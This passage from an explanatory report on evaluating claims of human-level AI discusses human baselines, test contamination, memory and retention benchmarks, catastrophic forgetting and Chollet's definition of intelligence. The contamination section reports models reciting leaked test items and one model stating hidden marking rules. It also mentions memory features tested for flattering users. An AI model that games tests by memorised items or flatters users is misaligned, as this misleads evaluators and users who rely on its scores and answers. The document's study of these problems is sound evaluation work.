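| Average, counting those puzzles as failures | 55.9 | Well ahead |
| Average, counting those puzzles as successes | 68.9 | Behind |
| Average on the first attempt only | 47.8 | Far ahead |
| Puzzles that at least one person solved | 98.8 | Far behind |

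LeGris and colleagues consider both extreme ways of treating the drop-outs unrealistic, but the true figure could be above or below 66. The 98.8 per cent is the share of puzzles that at least one person solved. About ten people tried each puzzle, and each person received only five, so it is not any individual's score. Reporting that "humans" score 98.8 per cent would compare one machine with hundreds of people.

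*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes a set of small video games without instructions, sets the human baseline for each level using only the people who completed it. The testers rank these players by how few actions they used and take the middle one, or the lower-ranked of the middle two if the number is even. For example, if ten people try a level, four finish in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions, and six give up, the baseline is 40. The scoring rule squares the ratio of the baseline to the system's number of actions, so a system that needs 50 actions gets (40/50)², or 64 per cent. With the best player as the baseline, it would get 16 per cent. But it also did better than seven of the ten people, since six gave up and one needed 60 actions. How the system compares with human level therefore depends on which people are used for the comparison.

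The baseline of finishers makes sense for measuring how efficiently a capable person learns a game, and one brilliant player affects it less than they would affect the best score. It reveals little about how a typical person performs. The designers kept a game if at least two of its ten testers completed every level, so the claim that humans can solve all the games could be true even if eight people in ten failed some of them. Burnell and colleagues avoid the best score because it is hard to put a margin of error on a maximum, and their most demanding example uses the 99th percentile instead.

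People and machines should also work under the same conditions, which is harder than it sounds. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, tested 20 models and 153 people on questions about pictures. When people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, 13 of the models beat them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, only 6 did. Kang and colleagues recommend the second arrangement, which is closest to how models take such tests. Even so, their participants could not zoom in. On one test that involves finding small details in large images, people scored 61 per cent, while the test's original publication reported 99. (The comparison is rough, because Kang and colleagues used a sample of the questions and only two answer options.)

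Readers usually can't check whether the test conditions were fair. Of 101 reports that introduced picture-question tests, Kang and colleagues found that 52 gave no human score, and only one mentioned a time limit for the people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, offers a useful minimum. It says developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and any important differences between the human test and the machine's.

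### The model or the whole system

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, but they see a problem with allowing internet search in a test of memory for historical events. The system can look up the answers, so the test measures search skill instead of memory. Tests of people normally exclude such tools for this reason. Burnell and colleagues let the designers of each test decide which tools to allow, as long as people taking the test get the same ones.

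Giving people and the model the same tools makes the comparison fair without turning it back into a memory test. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of history questions alone and 95 per cent with a search engine, while people answer 40 per cent from memory and 90 per cent with the same search engine. The model leads by 20 points in recall and by 5 points with search. Comparing the model's 95 with people's 40 gives a lead of 55 points, which measures neither recall nor search performance. To measure recall, a tester has to switch off search for both sides or, if the developer doesn't allow that, ask about something that is not on the internet.

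*ARC-AGI-3* appears to take the opposite position, but the conflict is smaller than it looks. Its official scores exclude any harness built for the games, because such a score partly measures the intelligence of the harness's designer. One such harness raised a model's score from 0 to 97 per cent on one game and left it at 0 on another. The official test still accepts any tools a developer has placed behind its general-purpose interface, where outsiders can't see them, and DeepMind's protocol concerns tools built into the product. A reasonable rule is to allow tools that the system has available for every task and exclude tools added for the test.

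### Detecting contamination

A held-out test loses its value if its items appear in the training data. Developers rarely publish that data for others to search, and *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a search for matching text misses paraphrased items, which still inflate scores. In a controlled experiment with a mathematics test, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that even a single copy of the test in the training data pushed the model's prediction error on it below the lowest level that training without the test should reach.

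Without the data, testers have to look for traces in the model's behaviour. One method is to give the model the first part of a question and see whether it reproduces the rest. Anand (2026) tried this on seven models in *How Much Is Left Matters* and found both false alarms and misses. Given 80 per cent of the words, the models exactly completed 6 per cent of the problems from a 2026 mathematics competition held after all seven had been trained. Such problems often end with a stock request like "Find m+n", which is easy to guess. The false alarms disappeared when the models saw 60 per cent of the words or less. Two models also showed almost no recall of an older test, although they descended from models that earlier researchers had found to recite it. A model's failure to reproduce a test is therefore weak evidence that it never benefited from it.

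When a model recites test items that were not in its input, that is much stronger evidence of a leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, answered a programming question and then wrote out the next four questions of the test in order, with the official solutions and a misspelling of "example". It reproduced 96 per cent of that test. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong across 20 tests, the model's average fell from 85 to 69, and it dropped from first to last among four models. The model could presumably have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them, so its real ability probably lies between the two figures.

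Testers can also rephrase questions without changing their meaning. A model that understands a question should do about as well as before, while one that relies on familiar wording should do worse. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) uses this method. Changing the rules is a tougher check because it makes the memorised answer wrong. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment with 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code had small changes, such as a new rule that filenames must be in lower case. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 76 to 63 per cent, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 84 to 68. Part of the drop could be because the new versions are harder. Testers could find out how much by having a group of human programmers attempt both versions.

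In one task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro had to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, but its instructions did not state each voice's range. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden marking program checks. A music student might guess the usual ranges, so this case proves little alone. But the model stated hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on only 1.

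Private test sets prevent many of these problems, but testing a model that runs on a company's computers means sending the questions to that company. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore divides its games into 25 public ones for demonstration, 55 for testing commercial models, with a small risk of leaks, and 55 that only a few partners receive. The designers also made the private games differ from the public ones, after finding that developers could overfit to the older puzzle sets.

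### Repeated runs and margins of error

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same system can solve a problem in the morning and fail it in the afternoon. Running the test several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. It does nothing about the luck involved in which tasks the tester happened to choose. For a test of n tasks, each of which the system attempts k times, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

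1.96 × √((B + W/k) / n)

Here B measures how much the system's success rate varies from task to task, and W measures how much its results vary when it repeats the same task. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a system always solves 40, never solves 20 and solves the other 40 half the time. Its true average success rate is 60 per cent, B is 0.14 and W is 0.10. One run gives a margin of error of 9.6 points either way. Ten runs reduce the margin to 7.6 points, and no number of runs would bring it below 7.3. One run on 400 similar tasks gives a margin of 4.8 points and takes 400 attempts, compared with 1,000 for ten runs on 100 tasks.

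The human comparison also needs a margin of error. If a system outscores 55 people in a sample of 100, the margin is about 10 percentage points, so the tester can't tell whether the system is above the median of the wider population. If it outscores 550 people in a sample of 1,000, the margin is about 3 points, and the tester can conclude that it is above the median.

Repeated runs must not count as extra chances. A system that solves a problem half the time will solve it at least once in five runs 97 per cent of the time, so a developer who reports the best of five can make an unreliable system look nearly perfect. People also benefit from extra attempts, as the rise from 47.8 to 64.2 per cent on the grid puzzles shows, so people and systems should get the same number. More runs narrow the margin of error, but that margin covers only chance. They do not correct the result if the questions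 have leaked or if the planning test really measures reading.

### Whether behaviour can settle the question

Even a perfectly run test measures only behaviour. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, think that this is enough. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that people judge each other's understanding by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside each other's heads, and that the evidence adds up even though no single test is decisive. They apply the same standard to language models and conclude that these already have general intelligence.

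The classic counterexample comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. A person can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines programmers who list all those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After each new remark, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. The machine would reply sensibly in any conversation of up to an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

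Block argues only that some ways of producing sensible answers are not intelligent, however good the answers are. He compares his machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and matches them by copying each one's moves against the other. Block does not claim that a machine must work like a human, or that designers deserve the credit for everything their machines do. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence.

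Nobody could build the complete table. If the interrogator had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn and took 30 turns, the table would need to cover 10⁹⁰ conversations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who revived the example in a 2026 comment on Daily Nous, considers the size irrelevant because, in his view, intelligence cannot consist of behaviour if an unintelligent system could in principle produce the right behaviour.

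McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies that the table may not be so stupid. If a program could model a human mind, an automatic process could convert it into a table of all its possible replies, without anyone composing them. The table would be a faster version of the original program, and anyone who accepts that the program has thoughts should accept that the table does too. The argument works only if such a program is possible, and McDermott argues that nobody can currently rule that out. McDermott also notes that the table needs a fixed time limit. A table built for an hour's conversation could be taught a card game in the fifth minute and play it properly in the fiftieth, because it has an entry for every possible history, but it would have no replies after the hour was up.

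Block's argument seems right about definitions, but it is a weaker objection to testing. The tables that people can build are incomplete, and they fail on questions their makers did not foresee. A contaminated model is partly such a table, which is why private items and altered rules expose it. Jones is also easy to catch if he plays only one grandmaster and has no second game to copy from. Burnell and colleagues define AGI as breadth of ability and deliberately ignore how a system gets its results. Under that definition, a machine that could do everything people can do would qualify even if Block was right about its inner life.

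Maudlin has a better objection to the comparison with people. We know from our own case roughly what goes on when a human solves a problem, and we have good reason to think that other people are similar. We lack that background with a machine. A shopper can recognise a piece of fruit at a glance, but not if she knows that somebody has been making convincing imitations. This is a fair point about evidence, and examiners already apply it to people. A perfect mark means less if the candidate had a phone, but examiners respond by taking away the phone and setting another paper, not by examining her brain. The remedy for doubtful behaviour is therefore often more behaviour under better conditions. Maudlin would not accept this as sufficient, and answered "No, of course not" when another commenter asked whether very good results alone could ever show that a system unlike us was intelligent.

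In *AI and the human mind*, a reply to Chen and colleagues, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes, because scientists do not fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. In Vannacci's view, token prediction explains what the models do without any need for intelligence, and establishing AGI would require behaviour that token prediction could not fully explain.

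That standard seems impossible to meet, because every computer's behaviour follows from its mechanism, however clever the behaviour is. "Predicting tokens" describes the form of a model's output and the aim of its early training, but not the calculations it makes to choose the next word of a proof. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, likewise hold that those who dismiss models as "just next-token predictors" have yet to justify the "just". If a known mechanism ruled out intelligence, a complete theory of the brain would rule it out in people. Vannacci could answer that the concept of intelligence comes from people, so no discovery about neurons could disqualify them. But then the objection is that the machine is not human, which does not depend on knowing how it works.

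## Testing recall and retention

Researchers use "recall" for three abilities that need separate tests. An office assistant program that names the capital of Mongolia retrieves a fact from training. If it repeats a name from the start of a long conversation, it holds information within a session. If it can repeat on Friday, in a new conversation, what a user told it on Monday, it has retained new experience.

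Retention matters most in the debate about AGI, largely because models already do well at the other two. In 2025, according to *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and got full marks for holding short texts in mind. A system that retains nothing starts every working day as its first. Its designers cannot make up for this in advance, since they do not know what its users will tell it. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, adds that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, whereas one without retention cannot build on its experience. (His own sample weights nevertheless give storage 7 per cent of the total score, less than the 10 per cent it gets when ten abilities count equally.)

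A person can remain intelligent after losing the ability to retain new information. Henry Molaison could form almost no new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953. He still scored above average on IQ tests, but he could not live alone. His case suggests that a machine could reason well without retention and still lack the breadth of a person's abilities.

### Storage and retrieval tests

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives ten marks out of a hundred for storing new information. Testers must ask the questions in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off. The usual gap between learning and testing is "48 hours' worth of experiences".

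| Type of memory | Marks | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | 4 | Learn the names, ages, jobs and hobbies of several invented people, and later say which one is the botanist |
| Meaningful | 3 | Read a new 3,000-word story with interlocking plots, and later explain the characters' motives |
| Verbatim | 3 | Repeat a phone number or a limerick, or name at least 90 per cent of a list of 10 to 20 words with few wrong additions |

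Some items test whether the system uses a fact without a reminder. For example, a user mentions that she now weighs 160 pounds instead of 155, and a week later asks for her body mass index. The system passes if it uses 160.

Retrieval has another ten marks. Six are for fluency, such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute, judged against a typical well-educated adult. The other four are for not making things up. In one item, the tester asks for the key strategy in Napoleon's South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never campaigned there.

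GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, both scored 0 out of 10 for storage and 4 out of 10 for retrieval, with all four points coming from fluency. The total score across all abilities more than doubled between the two models, so the improvement came from abilities other than memory.

The zero for storage follows from the way the system works. If the weights are fixed, the session is new and the tester has removed every outside store, the system has nowhere to keep the phone number. Better reasoning would not raise the score, but letting the product keep notes might. The rules ban external tools but do not specify whether an assistant's own saved notes count as one.

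### Memory features in 2026

ChatGPT and Claude can now carry information from one conversation to another. According to *PersistBench* (2026), software extracts short statements about the user, after each turn in ChatGPT and at the end of a session in Claude. Many products then paste all of these statements into the input of the next conversation. An assistant with this feature would probably pass the phone-number item if the software had saved the number.

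Saved statements can also do harm. *PersistBench* tests for "cross-domain leakage", in which an assistant brings up facts from one part of a user's life where they do not belong, and for whether memories make the assistant more likely to flatter the user. An assistant can recall a fact accurately and still show poor judgement in using it, for example by mentioning a user's divorce when she asks for a soup recipe.

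Older benchmarks mostly test whether a system can find a fact in a long history. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) describes LongMemEval as a set of 500 questions about conversations spread over roughly 33 months. Some are about facts that changed between conversations. If a user lived in Leeds in one conversation and in Cardiff in a later one, the system has to answer Cardiff. Burnell and colleagues count getting rid of outdated, wrong or irrelevant information as a separate ability that a good memory needs.

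*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models and six memory agents (systems with added software for managing memories) on conversations lasting weeks to months. It deducted marks when an answer relied on a fact that was no longer true. The systems often reused such facts, and the added software helped only slightly.

A system can give a wrong answer even when its memory works. Another benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, includes planted facts that conflict with the real world, and the system has to answer according to them. *CMI-Mem* (2026) warns that the model may find the right memory, detect the conflict and answer from its training instead. Testers can avoid this problem by inventing people and places that the model has no other information about.

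### Whether notes and long inputs count as memory

Hendrycks and colleagues would not treat a saved phone number as strong evidence of retention. They use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that use a strength to compensate for a weakness, creating an illusion of generality. One such workaround is to put everything the system might need into a very long input. They object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention and does not work for tasks that last weeks. For example, an assistant that takes in 50,000 words a day would fill a million-word input in 20 working days.

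Their other main example is document search, which finds relevant passages and adds them to the input. In their view, it hides that the model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training and has no memory of its own experience that it can update.

Burnell and colleagues judge every faculty only by its results. For memory, that means how much a system can keep track of, for how long and how accurately. They add that terms like "long-term memory" describe the human brain and may not fit machines. On this view, an assistant that reads about a colleague's peanut allergy in a text file counts as remembering it.

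Reynolds accepts that people also extend their abilities with tools such as notes, but points out that someone who loses a notebook can still function. He would test a system with all its aids, then with damaged ones (30 per cent of the documents missing or corrupted, say), and then with none. In his invented example, one system's retrieval score falls from 80 to 70 to 65 per cent across the three tests, which means the aids were only helping. Another's falls from 80 to 45 to 20 per cent because it relied on the aids for most of its retrieval.

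This test measures how much a system depends on its aids, which a buyer should want to know. It is a weaker test of whether the memory is real. Surgery ended Molaison's ability to form new memories, but that doesn't show that other people's memories are fake. If the notes are a permanent part of the product, deleting them is more like surgery than like hiding a person's notebook.

A stronger objection to notes is that they may not preserve what the software later needs. The software has to decide what to write down before anyone knows what will matter, and some things, such as the sound of a voice, are hard to put into words. Experiments are needed to determine whether this is a serious handicap.

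### Agents that keep their experience

Several teams in 2026 tested whether agents, models that act over many steps, work better when they have notes and past conversations to draw on. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains series of related problems in six fields, including software, disease forecasting and poker. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose tables and columns have obscure names. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. An agent that remembers the naming scheme should need fewer queries as the series goes on. Halfway through, the designers rename the tables, which makes part of what the agent has learned wrong.

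A high score in such a series could simply reflect a strong model. Asawa and colleagues therefore run the same system twice, once with its history and once starting afresh on every problem, and calculate

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 0.2 without its history and 0.4 with it, out of a maximum of 1, the gain is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 per cent of the available improvement. The best result was about 25 per cent. The table gives the average gain in per cent for two of the models.

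| How the system keeps its experience | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the input | 25.4 | 20.1 |
| Notes that the model writes for itself | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| Mem0, software that saves and retrieves memories | – | 20.2 |
| ACE, a playbook of lessons that grows after each problem | – | 8.6 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. It beat self-written notes, which evidently lose something useful, and ACE, the most expensive system, but it tied with Mem0 on gain. These series were only tens of problems long, however, and Hendrycks and colleagues' objection to long inputs concerns much longer stretches of work. The agents also formed wrong beliefs early on and kept them even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

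Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, ran a similar comparison on machine-learning research. They gave five agents series of three to five related problems, such as forecasting traffic or electricity data, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and code from problem to problem, and the other started each problem afresh. After a quarter of the time, the best solutions from the copies with a history scored an average of 24 points higher on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still doing better with a history than without one. Only Sonnet 4.6's final answers improved much, by 7.6 points.

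Experience mostly gave the agents a head start. They produced a first working solution sooner, and sometimes a better one. After Qin and colleagues subtracted this head start, no agent had any remaining advantage from experience. A head start is useful, but an agent can get one by reusing earlier code without understanding anything new about the problem.

Qin and colleagues tried to separate the effect of lessons from that of leftover code. They wiped four of the agents before each problem and gave them only cards on which the agents had summarised their earlier findings. They also tried cards from an unrelated series for comparison. With the relevant cards, three agents produced first solutions that were 2.6 to 5.9 points better but then made slower progress, while Sonnet 4.6 produced worse first solutions but then made faster progress. Final results hardly improved. In one run, very specific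 cards kept Sonnet using a weaker forecasting method. The evidence is weak, since most of the study's comparisons come from a single pair of runs, but it fits the stubbornness that Asawa and colleagues saw.

Results are hard to interpret without a fresh copy of the system for comparison. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents work through 120 series of five professional assignments and must pass each one to reach the next. One series follows an engineer who lists the bug fixes for a chip, tests them, adapts them and then writes a notice for customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the 600 assignments when it got feedback and a second try. Across 17 systems, the median share of series still going fell from 62.5 per cent after the first assignment to 8.3 per cent after the fifth.

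This result suggests a failure to build on experience but does not establish one. A system that learned nothing and had a 62.5 per cent chance of passing each assignment would complete 9.5 per cent of the series. Later assignments also have longer marking lists, and this extra difficulty could mask some learning. The team says that a comparison with systems reset before each series would show what retained knowledge contributes, but did not run one. None of these three studies included GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the claims of September 2026.

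### Catastrophic forgetting

All the agents in these studies had fixed weights. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts the weights as experience comes in. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, demonstrated in 1989, in which training a network on something new destroys what it could do before. This happens because the same weights serve many tasks. When a network is trained on task B, the loss counts only errors on B, so training can change weights that task A relies on without any penalty.

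To measure forgetting, researchers retest every task after each round of training and put the results in a grid. Here is a made-up example with accuracy in per cent.

| After training on | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 35 | 20 |
| then B | 60 | 85 | 30 |
| then C | 55 | 75 | 80 |

Write a(i, j) for the accuracy on task j after round i. After k rounds, forgetting on an earlier task j is its best previous score minus its present one:

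F(j) = max a(i, j) over all i < k, minus a(k, j)

Learning B cuts the score on A from 90 to 60, so forgetting on A is 30 points. After the system learns C, forgetting is 35 points on A and 10 on B, an average of 22.5. Researchers should report this average alongside the average final accuracy (here 70), because a system that never learns anything has nothing to forget and so gets a perfect forgetting score of zero.

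A model can score lower on a test without having lost the knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a study by Kotha and colleagues in which training on a new task changed which kind of task the model inferred it was doing, rather than erasing the old ability. A tester can check for this by wording the old questions in several ways before concluding that the skill is lost.

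*Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) sorts the remedies into four families. Replay mixes old examples, or imitations that the model writes itself, into the new training data. Architectural methods typically give each new task some weights of its own and leave the old ones alone. Gradient methods alter each training step so that it interferes less with earlier tasks. Regularisation adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered before. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, uses roughly this loss:

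loss = loss on B + λ × Σ Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after task A, Fᵢ is an estimate of how much A depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network forgets A if λ is too small and cannot learn B if λ is too large. Among the other remedies, replay needs the old data or a good substitute, and separate weights help only if the system can identify which set to use for a new problem.

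How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They repeated this dozens of times with different settings and retested the model's older abilities on six standard benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the old scores stayed almost the same as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar levels on the new task only when the old scores fell, and they fell most when the new task was mathematics.

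Shenfeld and colleagues think forgetting depends on how far training shifts the model's answers on the new task. They measure the shift as KL divergence:

KL = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y)), summed over all possible answers y

where p(y) is the probability of an answer before training and q(y) is its probability afterwards. They studied this in a toy network that had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, with any even digit counting as correct for an even picture. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 the network starts with probabilities of 0.5 for "4", 0.1 for "0" and 0.4 for "9". Training could change these to 0.83, 0.16 and 0.01, a divergence of about 1.2. It could also change them to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, a divergence of about 3.2. Both networks now give an even answer 99 per cent of the time, but the second has moved much further and should forget more.

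KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the toy network and 71 per cent in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also identified the correct answers closest to the toy network's original ones and trained it to imitate them. The network then forgot even less than it had with reinforcement learning, which suggests that staying close to the original answers is what protects old abilities.

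Other experiments broadly agree. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found less forgetting with reinforcement learning in both Llama and Qwen models, and traced the advantage to training on the model's own outputs. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting in large robot-control models that learned successive tasks by reinforcement learning. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that the same small Qwen model learned the new task faster by imitation, and that KL divergence did not fully predict how much the model forgot.

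These results are encouraging for skills but less so for facts. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model already gives occasionally. A model learning a random ten-digit phone number this way would need around ten billion guesses to get it right once. For now, storing the number in a saved note works much better.

### A practical retention test

A tester with access to a product, a group of volunteers and about a week can combine these ideas in one test.

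1. Write 120 invented facts, with some preferences and procedures among them, and divide them into three batches of 40. One fact might be that Orla Venn, a botanist, keeps bees. Ask about all of them before teaching any, to find out how many the system gets right by guessing.
2. Teach the facts in ordinary conversation and test them at once. Burnell and colleagues' distinction is useful here: a fact that the system cannot give now is a failure of learning, and one that it loses later is a failure of memory.
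3. Close the session. Record whether the system can keep notes, and give the volunteers the same permission.
4. Wait, and fill the gap with other work. An idle week does nothing to a model with fixed weights, so the interference matters more than the clock. Include similar material, such as a second botanist who keeps hens.
5. Correct one fact in each batch, or ten for a reliable error rate. Orla has sold the bees and now keeps goats.
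6. Open a new session and test one batch after a day, another after three days and the last after a week. Reusing a batch would remind the system of the answers. Ask for the corrected facts, the old versions and the facts that did not change.
7. Put the same questions to a fresh copy of the system that never had the lesson.

Reynolds, whose schedule this is, measures retention by dividing the later score by the score straight after the lesson. That gives credit for guessing. On questions with four options, a system that guesses gets 25 per cent. If it scores 100 per cent after the lesson and 25 per cent a week later, it has forgotten everything, yet his formula gives 25 per cent retention. Subtracting the score from before the lesson corrects this:

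retention = (later score − score before) / (score straight after − score before)

The example now comes out at zero. For comparison, Reynolds suggests that people might keep 85 per cent of such material after a day and 70 per cent after a week. He offers these figures only as rough guides, and the volunteers' results are a better standard.

At least a few questions should depend on a fact without mentioning it, as in the test with the user's weight. If an assistant answers "goats" when the tester asks what Orla keeps, but suggests a beekeeping veil for her birthday, it has stored the correction from bees to goats but failed to use it.

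## Testing transfer to new tasks

To show transfer, an assistant has to do one task better or worse because of what it learned on another. Remembering every fact in a retention test isn't enough, because an assistant could do that and be no better at any other task.

### Near, far and negative transfer

Transfer is near when the two tasks have a lot in common and far when they share only something abstract. A Spanish speaker who picks up Italian quickly shows near transfer. A runner who has learned to pace herself over long distances and later divides her time better in an exam may show far transfer, if the running is the cause. Transfer is negative when old learning gets in the way, as when a British driver in France looks the wrong way before pulling out.

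A tester can measure transfer by the head start it gives on the new task or by the share of practice it saves:

head start = (first score with earlier learning) − (first score without it)

practice saved = (attempts needed from scratch − attempts needed after earlier learning) / (attempts needed from scratch)

If a program needs 200 attempts to reach a set score in a game from scratch, but only 50 after learning a similar game, the earlier learning has saved 150 attempts, or 75 per cent. If it had needed 260 attempts after learning the similar game, the saving would be −30 per cent, which is negative transfer. A learner can have a big head start on a new task and still save little time in mastering it. For example, a pianist who takes up the organ plays the right notes at once but may need nearly as long as anyone else to master the pedals.

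Neither measure counts the practice needed for the earlier learning. If the first game took 1,000 attempts to learn and that learning saves 150 attempts on each similar game, the total saved exceeds 1,000 only after seven more games.

Both measures require a copy of the learner that never had the earlier experience. Researchers can easily train a small network twice, once with the first game and once without. But a language model has learned from much of the internet, and a copy without that training couldn't read the instructions. Researchers could instead remove only the relevant pages, but they would have to find them all, and training the model again would be very expensive.

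Testers also can't easily tell which tasks are new to such a model. A newly written riddle may closely resemble many already posted on online forums. If the model solves it at the first attempt, the formula gives a large saving, but the model may have learned from similar riddles during training.

### Chollet's theory

Chollet (2019) addresses a similar problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argues that a score on a task is weak evidence of intelligence because developers can raise it by building in what they know about the task (priors) or by using more data. He imagines a table that lists situations from a video game with the right action for each, and a new situation is treated like the most similar one in the table. With enough recorded play, the table could be enough to play that game expertly, but it would be useless for any other game.

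His real example was OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it. A chess program's skill doesn't support the same inference, because the programmers used their own general ability to create it.

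Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill across a range of tasks, relative to priors, experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. In simplified notation, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as success on a task, and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it. C is one possible course of training, p(C) is its probability, and the sum covers only courses that bring the system up to θ. A system that learns the task half the time therefore gets about half the credit.

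The other three quantities are fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. (This is Kolmogorov complexity again, as in Legg and Hutter's formula.)

- P, for priors, is the fraction of that program that the system already has at the start.
- E, for experience, is the relevant and new information that the system meets in training. If a slow learner fails to absorb something, it counts again the next time.
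- G, for generalisation difficulty, is the fraction still missing when one has both the system's starting state and the simplest program that fits the training examples perfectly.

Chollet illustrates G with points on a line. The point −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also labelled "true". A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. A program needs extra length to prepare for such surprises, and Chollet gives no credit for tasks on which the simplest rule is good enough. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, wanted to reward agents that prefer the simplest explanation.

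The following made-up learners all reach the same skill on one task.

| Learner | P | E | G | G / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Mostly pre-programmed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slow learner gets half the credit because it had to see much of the information more than once. The pre-programmed system gets almost none because its designers left it little to work out.

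The same tools can measure the distance between tasks. If the shortest program for one game is 1,000 bits long, someone who already has the program for a second game might need only 150 more bits to write the first. The generalisation difficulty would then be 0.15, which counts as near transfer, whereas 0.9 would count as far transfer.

Chollet also describes degrees of generalisation in words.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
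|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing uncertain | A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible position |
| Local | New cases of a known task | Telling cats from dogs in unseen photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a family of related tasks | Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People |

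In 2019 Chollet thought that arguably no AI system had reached the broad level of generalisation. He uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation across the range of tasks that people deal with, and he considers a universal scale like Legg and Hutter's a mistake.

A task can be new to the system without being new to its developers. In the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved the geometric puzzles found in intelligence tests. Even if a particular puzzle was new to the program, Evans knew that kind of puzzle and had already worked out how to solve it. Chollet wants tests to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have met, because otherwise a test may mostly measure the developers' ability rather than the system's.

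### Objections to the theory

The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence can be reduced to efficiency in acquiring skill, though it grants that this efficiency is one sign of it. One speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring a skill is a process. Chollet can accept most of this, since he offers his definition as a useful guide for research rather than the only correct one.

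A patient might object that she does not care how efficiently a robot surgeon learned surgery. Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when the task is fixed in advance, but thinks it is inadequate when a system has to deal with situations its makers did not plan for. Oddly, though, his formula would give a score near zero to a machine that could already do everything people can do, because the machine would have very high priors on every human task. It would still qualify as AGI under a definition based on breadth of ability. The definition in *ARC-AGI-3*, a paper Chollet co-wrote, requires an AGI to be able to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person, and the machine's existing skills would not show whether it could.

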